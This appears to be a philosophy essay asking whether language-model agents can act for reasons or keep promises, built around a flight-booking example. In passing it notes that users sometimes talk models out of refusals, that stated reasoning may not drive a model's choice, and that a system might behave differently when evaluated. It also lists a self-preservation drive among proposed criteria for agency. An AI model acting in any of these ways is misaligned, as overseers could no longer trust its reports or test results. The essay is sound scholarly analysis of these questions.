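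In Young's experiment, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a quarter of all runs. He had set the models to take the most probable token each time, so random sampling is unlikely to explain many of these changes. Some hints may deserve a response, however. If a professor favours answer B, that is some evidence for B, and deferring to the professor would not show that a person had never made up their mind. Changing an answer because of an irrelevant visual pattern would be harder to defend.

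A model's choice can also vary when the prompt stays the same. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read a résumé and say whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. They ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight that produced mixed verdicts, averaging 46 per cent in favour. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified tended to make a "no" more likely.

These mixed verdicts are strong evidence that the written reasoning sometimes determines the verdict. The prompt and the model were the same in every run, so the difference between acceptance and rejection must have come from the random choice of tokens, and the verdict cannot have been fixed before the model began writing. But chance also helped to determine which considerations the model wrote down, and so whether the candidate got an interview. Given the text, the verdict may follow from a consideration relevant to the job,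 but across runs the choice is closer to picking than to choosing, even though the model gives a reason each time.

A language model's parameters don't change when it answers, so at a later turn in the conversation its earlier choice normally persists only as text that it reads again, along with whatever the user has said since. Han and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that answers can change under adversarial pressure while the reasoning holds. In such a case the written considerations are unchanged but no longer control the outcome. A person who changed her mind in this way might have given in to pressure or learned something new, and one would need to know which to judge whether her first decision had failed to guide her or she had good reason to revise it.

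## Whether language models can act for reasons or be bound by a commitment

Suppose a woman asks an agent, a language model that can search websites and send emails, to book her the cheapest flight to Oslo. A colleague is making the same trip and hates flying alone, so the agent emails him, "I'll put you both on the same flight." It then finds that the cheapest seat costs €90 and is the last one on the plane. Another flight has room for both but costs €140. If a language model can make a promise, booking the cheapest flight would break the one it made to the colleague.

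The agent might write a paragraph about the promise and book the €90 seat anyway, or never mention the promise and book the other flight. The reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that influence its choice. To establish that the promise was a reason for the agent, one has to find out how it affected the agent's choice.

### What the promise would have to do

At a minimum, the agent needs an internal state that carries the information that it made the promise, and this state must count against booking the €90 seat. An experimenter could test this by changing the circumstances. The agent should book the cheap seat if she deletes the email from its records, or if the colleague writes back that he no longer minds flying alone. But it should still pay the extra €50 if the email instead says "You won't have to fly by yourself", because that is much the same promise. An agent that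 passed many tests like these would be responding to the promise, not just to the wording of an email.

Being bound by the promise takes more than treating it as a reason. Suppose a secretary takes over the booking from someone else and finds the email with the promise. The colleague is relying on it, which gives the secretary a good reason to pay the extra €50, but she has not promised anything herself. The agent might likewise treat the promise as a reason without being bound by it, perhaps because what it writes binds only the woman it was writing for. To be bound, it would have to treat the promise as its own. It would then look only for flights with two free seats, and if it had to break the promise, it would tell the colleague and try to make amends.

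A promise also differs from a walker's commitment to the path she has chosen. She can abandon the path whenever she has a good reason to, without asking anyone. The agent cannot release itself from its promise by changing its mind, though the colleague can release it. So a system that commits itself to plans may still be unable to make a promise. But a promise could hardly bind a system if nothing it settled on ever guided its later behaviour.

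### Whether an optimiser can hold to a promise

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms, or standards for what one ought to do, cannot govern the language models now in use. The argument concerns models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rank a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a single number. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers. The argument runs as follows:

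1. A system that norms govern must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them.
2. It must also be able to stop what it is doing when it detects that it is about to cross such a boundary.
3. A system whose every step maximises a single score can do neither, because it puts everything on one scale and always proceeds to the highest-scoring option.
4. Language models trained by RLHF are systems of this kind.
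5. Therefore, norms cannot govern them.

To illustrate the second premise, Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless data. The pilot stops because it would be wrong to continue, not because stopping has a higher score. Sarma thinks the alarm that makes the pilot stop cannot be a conclusion reached by reasoning. A system cannot rely on failed reasoning to discover the failure, and any monitor added to check the reasoning would need another to check it. The alarm must interrupt the reasoning directly, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a stove.

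The flight shows what the third premise means, and also where the argument runs into difficulty. Imagine two programs that could choose the flight. The weighting program gives a flight 100 points if it keeps the promise, then subtracts a point for every euro it costs. The filtering program discards any flight that would break the promise, then takes the cheapest one left. The table compares them when the flight that keeps the promise costs €140 and when it costs €240:

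| Price of keeping the promise | Score for keeping it | Score for the €90 seat | Weighting program | Filtering program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €140 | −40 | −90 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| €240 | −140 | −90 | Breaks it | Keeps it |

The weighting program breaks the promise if doing so saves more than €100, while the filtering program keeps the promise however much breaking it would save, even though its last step is to minimise the price.

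Now suppose an engineer trains a network on bookings in which keeping a promise never costs more than €80 extra. The reward falls by one point for each euro spent and by 100 points for each broken promise. A network that works like either program earns the highest possible reward. Sarma is right that this kind of training needs a single score, but the score does not determine which program the network will resemble.

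The fourth premise therefore confuses how the system was trained with what it does afterwards. The reward model normally plays no part when the agent books a flight. Picking the most probable token at each step does maximise probability, but a booking might be the most probable option because an earlier computation in the network has excluded the alternative.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that people who say language models only predict text mistake the training objective for the mechanism that achieves it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, training may produce one. Her argument undermines the inference from how a model was trained to what it cannot do, but it does not establish that any current model contains a filter for promises, which would require examining the models.

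Sarma replies to two proposals that resemble the filtering program. One is to rank a system's objectives, so that it pursues the second only once it has satisfied the first. Sarma answers that the point at which the system stops pursuing the first objective reveals how much of it the system will trade away. This is a fair answer for an objective that comes in degrees, such as accuracy, but not for the promise to the colleague, which the agent either keeps or breaks.

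The other proposal is to add an external filter. Sarma says that such a filter manages the system without making it responsive to norms, and that no finite list of rules can cover every situation a norm applies to. A filter that searched the agent's emails for the word "promise" would miss a promise worded as "I'll put you both on the same flight." But a filter that developed inside the network during training would not be external, and it would not have to work from a list.

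Users can sometimes talk a model into doing what it was trained to refuse, and Sarma takes this as evidence that refusals are only heavily weighted preferences. It is some evidence, but a filtering agent could fail in the same way if the woman persuaded it that its email had not been a promise. Researchers could test for the difference by continuing to raise the price of the second flight while leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent always gave way at around the same price, that would suggest it was weighing the commitment against the price. If it never gave way, it might have a filter or just a very large weight, and researchers would have to examine the network to find out which.

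The first premise also sets a stricter standard than people expect of each other. A sensible person would break the promise and apologise if the only flight with two seats cost €10,000, or if the cheap flight were her last chance to reach a dying parent. If the requirement of absolute boundaries covered every promise, hardly anybody would be bound by one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that a promise is a reason to disregard certain other reasons, such as small savings or a change of mood, but not all. On that account, someone who would break her word in an emergency can still be bound by it on an ordinary day.

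### Whether the same argument would exclude evolved animals

Natural selection also optimises, at least loosely, since it favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants. Sarma denies that this counts against people. Selection shaped our minds, but the mechanisms it produced work by their own logic and do not calculate reproductive success. A rat drinks water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value, because sweetness was a good sign of food for its ancestors. Sarma adds that selection also produced the brain mechanisms that let people override an impulse.

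This is a good defence of people and rats, but it works equally well for a trained network, which also does what it was trained to do whether or not that would now earn a reward. If a history of optimisation excludes a system, the argument excludes people too. Someone has to examine the network itself, rather than rely on a description of RLHF, if what matters is how the system works now.

Sarma could point out that RLHF shapes a model more closely than selection shapes an animal, because RLHF adjusts the network's connection strengths directly, while selection acts on genes and leaves much of the animal's behaviour to be learned. But the reward covers only the answers the model produced in training, which may never have included a promise about a flight. And the training, however thorough, is over by the time the agent makes the booking.

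Another defence is that optimisation describes every step a language model takes but not every step a person takes. According to one theory of the brain, though, everything people do minimises a single quantity called free energy. Sarma answers that this theory can redescribe any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, which shows only that optimisation is a flexible description. Someone defending the agent can give the same answer. Any choice maximises a score that gives 1 to whatever the chooser does and 0 to everything else, so a language model can be described as a maximiser and still have a filter.

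### Choices that no weighting settles

A different objection concerns choices in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. One can test for such a choice by slightly improving one option. If the two were equally good, any improvement would settle the matter, but the student might still be undecided even if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war.

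The weighting program never faces a hard choice of this kind. When the second flight costs €190, both flights score −90, but changing the price by one euro breaks the tie. Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Wang does not apply this directly to language models, which can discuss both sides of a dilemma and call it hard. But Wang regards a model that does this as playing the part of a decision-maker, since it does not want the money or sunny weather it writes about.

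The objection that the trip is not the language model's own is less persuasive when we compare the model with a human travel agent. The agent does not want to go to Oslo either, but his client's wish for a cheap ticket can still be a reason for him to look for one. He may also have his own reasons for doing what clients want, such as his wages or his pride in the job. A critic could say that the language model has nothing comparable, but that is a narrower objection.

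Wang also sketches a way for an agent to detect hard choices, which is to give it several sets of weights and see whether they agree. Suppose that the agent uses three weighting programs, which value the promise at 80, 100 and 120 points:

| Extra cost of keeping the promise | 80 points | 100 points | 120 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Clear |
| €95 | Break | Keep | Keep | Hard |
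| €105 | Break | Break | Keep | Hard |
| €150 | Break | Break | Break | Clear |

The choice stays hard when the cost rises from €95 to €105, just as the student's choice would stay hard if one option improved slightly. Nobody has built and tested this version of the agent. The disagreement would also have to reflect weightings that are all reasonable, rather than uncertainty about which one is right.

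After identifying a hard choice, the agent would still have to resolve it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation rather than just picking one, as with a coin toss. The student might think about what kind of son he wants to be and come to care more about one side than he did before. Wang takes it as a fact that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in this way. Some programs do revise their own rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes. People's capacity to reconsider their goals also comes from outside sources, such as evolution and upbringing, but Wang replies that people do not usually use it to serve a higher authority.

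### Governing oneself

Sarma cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) for the view that an agent needs a similar ability, to step back from its immediate motives and govern them by principles. Korsgaard accepts that other animals act, but she thinks they cannot step back from their instincts and ask whether to follow them. A person can, and when she acts on a principle she endorses, the action is hers and not just the effect of an impulse.

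Her view develops Immanuel Kant's. In one of his examples, Kant asked whether a person in need of money could borrow it by making a promise to repay that they knew they couldn't keep. If everyone acted on that principle, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would achieve nothing. A self-governing booking agent would similarly ask whether it could act on the principle "I will break my word whenever it saves money", and the answer would determine which flight it booked.

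Much of this account describes a role. The agent would need a state that inclines it towards the €90 seat, a process that evaluates acting on that inclination, and a connection that lets the result of the evaluation stop the booking. Engineers could build a review step with these connections, and researchers could test it by changing its result and seeing whether the booking changes. A review that checked the booking against a principle somebody else had supplied might not be enough, because Korsgaard requires an agent to endorse its principles. The agent need not have invented them, and people also learn most of their principles from others. The functionalist would then need to find something that plays the role of endorsing a principle, such as considering objections to it and keeping it unless they are good.

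Someone might still insist that endorsement happens from a first-person point of view that no such description captures. That would be a different objection, about what the agent's states mean to it.

### Whether the promise means anything to the agent

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of intentionality, the property of being *about* something. A calendar entry that reads "Oslo, Tuesday" is about a trip only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. When someone thinks about a trip to Oslo, the thought is about Oslo whether or not anybody interprets it, so its intentionality is *original*, or intrinsic. Searle held that running a program is never enough for original intentionality, because a program only specifies how to manipulate symbols by their form.

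Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses this distinction to argue that systems built like current language models cannot be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
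4. Transformer-based systems, the family that includes most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor this ability, and so lack free will of that kind.
5. Therefore, they are not morally responsible for what they do.

The second and fourth premises already imply that the booking agent cannot commit itself to anything. Keshet gives the example of a person who intends to keep a promise, who understands what she is committed to, can recognise later whether she did it, and can accept the commitment as hers or disown it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because the reading meant nothing to it. On Keshet's view, the agent's email to the colleague is more like the thermometer's reading than the person's promise.

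The paper's title refers to the random draw that a program often uses to pick the next token. Keshet is right that drawing tokens at random does not make the agent the author of its choice. But the program can instead always take the most probable token. This removes chance from that step and leaves the dispute about meaning unchanged, so the argument has to rest on something other than the random draw.

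Keshet gives several arguments for the fourth premise. One is that training rewards the model for capturing statistical regularities in language, not for understanding. By itself, this argument has the same weakness as Sarma's argument from RLHF, because the training objective does not determine what the trained network does. Another argument is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A system trained only on text learns each word only through its relations to other words, so it seems unable to connect words to the things they stand for. Keshet acknowledges that some models also process images or sound, but cites studies in which their output depends mostly on the text.

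The booking agent has some contact with the world beyond text. When it buys a seat, the airline has one fewer to sell, and the colleague's reply changes what the agent does next. People can dispute whether this is the right kind of contact. But someone who thinks contact is what matters can say what further connections the agent would need, and engineers can try to supply them.

The ability to regard an action as one's own is also partly testable. Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. An experimenter could show the agent its own email, ask whether it stands by what it wrote, and see whether the answer affects the booking. If the agent said yes and then bought the €90 seat, its answer would be little evidence that it regarded the commitment as its own.

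The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is harder to test. Keshet replies to the functionalist that equivalent inputs and outputs do not establish that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists in Putnam's sense agree, because they also count the internal states between inputs and outputs. But Keshet adds that functional organisation is not enough for moral responsibility without intrinsic significance and authorship. If intrinsic significance is something beyond any functional organisation, even a complete account of the agent's inner workings could not establish that it had made a promise.

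Wang reaches a similar position about reasons by a shorter route:

1. Nothing can respond to a practical reason unless it has intentionality.
2. No known AI has intentionality.
3. Therefore, no known AI responds to practical reasons.

Wang's example is a choice between arriving slightly early with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian and arriving slightly late with everyone safe. A human driver takes the second option in response to the reasons for it. A self-driving car may also take it every time, even if the first option is made slightly better, but only because its algorithm ranks the second option higher. Wang adds that responding to reasons consists neither in how a system behaves nor in how it would behave in other circumstances, and that nobody can train or code it into a system. Wang cites other philosophers for these claims and does not argue for them at length.

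If that is correct, the booking agent could pass every test that deletes emails or rewords promises and still not respond to the promise as a reason. But Wang does not explain what the driver has that the car lacks, apart from intentionality itself. The example is persuasive partly because the car's algorithm is so narrow. An algorithm with a fixed ranking cannot take account of a new reason, such as an injured passenger who will die without prompt treatment, unless somebody has included it. A human driver's ability to do so is a functional difference.

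Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection produced our brains much as designers produce a machine. A defender of Searle can reply that natural selection does not interpret anything, and that the woman knows she is thinking of Oslo without consulting her evolutionary history. But this reply depends on her knowledge of her own mind, and she has no such access to anyone else's. If she credits her colleague with original intentionality, she must be relying on his behaviour, his similarity to her or some theory of what produces such intentionality.

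### Finding beliefs and goals inside a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes what such a theory might say about propositional attitudes, such as believing that the flight is full or wanting it to be cheap. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of principle for working out what an internal state represents. One is based on what the state correlates with, and the other on how the system uses it. To apply them to the agent, we would check whether some pattern of activations occurs when there is an outstanding promise, and then whether changing that pattern changes the booking. Chalmers thinks that neither kind is sufficient alone and that nobody has a complete theory.

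Experimenters applied both principles to the chess and Sokoban networks when they read future moves from the activations and then changed those activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) had similarly altered how a network represented the tiles in the board game Othello, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board.

In other results, a model's use of information has depended on the prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also gave suitable travel advice, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers points out that a prompt about a tower in Rome did not lead the model to name the Eiffel Tower. If the agent's use of information about its promise depended on the prompt in the same way, the agent might keep the promise when asked about the colleague and ignore it when asked about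 the fare.

Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a system that would record an AI's main propositional attitudes as they occur. For the flight, part of the log might read:

- Judgement: I told the colleague that they would be on the same flight.
- Judgement: The €90 flight has one seat left.
- Goal: Keep my word to the colleague.
- Action: Book the €140 flight.

An extended version would also log reasons, by linking one entry to another when the first played a substantial part in producing the second. Without a link from the promise to the booking, the list would not rule out that the agent chose the second flight for its departure time. The link therefore matters most in deciding whether the promise was a reason.

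Chalmers avoids the dispute about minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat has these, since it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. This is sensible for researchers who want to predict what a system will do. But having generalised attitudes does not settle whether a system acts for reasons or can be bound by a commitment, because nobody thinks that a thermostat can be bound by a promise. For that, a system would need attitudes that combine and conflict in much richer ways. Chalmers leaves open whether any AI has beliefs in the full sense, and suspects that some disputes about "belief" are partly verbal.

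### How much a functionalist should require

Sekatskaya applies functionalism to propose five criteria for a genuine digital agent: a drive to preserve itself, the ability to start actions without a prompt, psychological continuity over time, weak responsiveness to reasons, and a stable personality. She thinks current reasoning models already meet some of these criteria and future ones could meet them all.

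The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call an agent weakly responsive to reasons if it has a mechanism that, in at least one alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agent that booked the €90 seat could meet this criterion if it would have paid €140 to book for a blind colleague who needed help at the airport. Acting differently in another situation is not enough. The bank's program would have granted the loan if the applicant had offered her car as security, but it recognised no reason to do so. Whether an agent meets the criterion therefore depends on what counts as recognition, which the criterion does not define.

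Sekatskaya argues that language models may do more than follow fixed rules. A model that must be honest, helpful and harmless has to judge what each requires, for example when someone asks it about a friend's mediocre novel. She asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. The booking agent may well track what the woman wants, but it could do so without treating her wishes as reasons, just as a spam filter can track which emails she wants to read. The question is whether it can also give weight to the colleague's reliance on it, which counts against what the woman asked for.

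She also cites work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on an internal workspace in Claude models, and takes it to show decisively that something like human deliberation determines what the models write. Evidence that a state influences the output is not enough to show this, because the state may not result from weighing anything.

Continuity matters for promises. Sekatskaya follows other philosophers in holding that a language model's beliefs and intentions most plausibly belong to a single conversation, since information carries forward within it. The agent made its promise during the same task, so on this view the same subject made the promise and has to keep it. If it had made the promise in another conversation last month and now had only a saved copy of the email, it would be more like the secretary who took over the booking. Sekatskaya thinks full digital agency will require a memory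 that lasts across conversations.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure "functional intentionality" for the purposes of regulation, without claiming that any system is conscious or morally responsible. Evaluators would give a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five features of its behaviour: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). The total score is the average:

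score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

Systems that score below 1 are at level 0, and those that score 3.6 or more are at level 4, the highest. The levels are meant to indicate how much human oversight a system needs.

Temporal commitment means persisting with a plan over time and despite interruptions. This is close to commitment in the middle sense of "decision", but it differs from keeping a promise. An agent that relentlessly pursues the lowest fare, foresees that the colleague will be upset, and books the €90 seat might score 4 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 3 for volition, 4 for temporal commitment and 4 for coherence. Its average of 3.6 would be enough for the highest level, even though the promise had no influence on the agent.

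The proposal does draw attention to memory, which promises depend on. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that designers control features such as how long a system keeps its memories. If designers removed the agent's memory between steps and its score for temporal commitment fell to 0, its average would drop to 2.8, or level 2. The agent would also be unable to take account of a promise it had made a few steps earlier. Chiappetta and Mahari say that the test still needs validation, and they warn that a system might behave differently during an evaluation. Because the test scores only behaviour, it could not distinguish a filter from a very large weight.

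### Which objections evidence could answer

Objections to treating language models as agents differ in what would answer them. Some critics argue that current systems lack a specific capacity. They can accept that deciding is a functional kind and deny only that these systems fill the role. Others argue that agency requires intrinsic intentionality in addition to any functional organisation, so they reject the functionalist premise itself, at least for practical decisions.

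| What the agent is said to lack | Who raises it | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint that savings cannot outweigh | Sarma | Raising the price, then looking for a filter in the network |
| An alarm that halts the booking | Sarma | Finding a mechanism that does this and disabling it |
| The ability to identify and resolve hard choices | Wang | Small improvements to one option, and changes of preference after deliberation |
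| The ability to step back from its motives | Korsgaard | Changing the result of its review and watching the booking |
| Contact with what its words stand for | Keshet, following Harnad | Tracing and extending its connections to the world |
| Intrinsic intentionality | Searle, Keshet and Wang | Nothing about its functional organisation alone |

Sarma's objection is one of those that name a missing capacity, even though the paper dismisses functionalism as confusing imitation with the real thing. Sarma specifies the missing mechanism by what it must do, leaves open how a system might realise it, and says that the specification applies equally to biological, artificial and institutional systems. This is a functionalist specification. The paper uses "functionalism" to mean the view that indistinguishable behaviour is enough, and rejects that view.

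Sarma nevertheless holds that outside observers can use failures such as flattery and invented facts to establish that the mechanism is absent, but can never establish that it is present. People also flatter and invent things, and Sarma says that a person who does so still has the capacity but is not using it. If so, such failures alone cannot establish that a machine lacks the mechanism either. A mechanism that detects a conflict with a promise and stops the booking would be a cause with effects, so researchers could look for it. They have found and altered such causes in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

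Keshet's argument contains objections of both kinds, so whether a result counts for or against it depends on which part is at stake. If the agent reconciled its statements about promises and kept to them in its bookings, this would weaken the claim that it cannot regard an action as its own, but not the claim about intrinsic intentionality. The inconsistencies Keshet describes are also no evidence for that second claim, since it would apply equally to an agent whose statements were perfectly consistent.

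A position between the two is also possible. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and someone could hold that the right functional organisation, connected to the world in the right way, produces it. The requirement would then be legitimate, and evidence about the agent's organisation could help show whether the agent met it. Searle would disagree, since he thought brains have causal powers that no program can supply merely by running. Anyone who takes his side needs to say which powers these are and how they make a thought about Oslo mean something to the person who has it.
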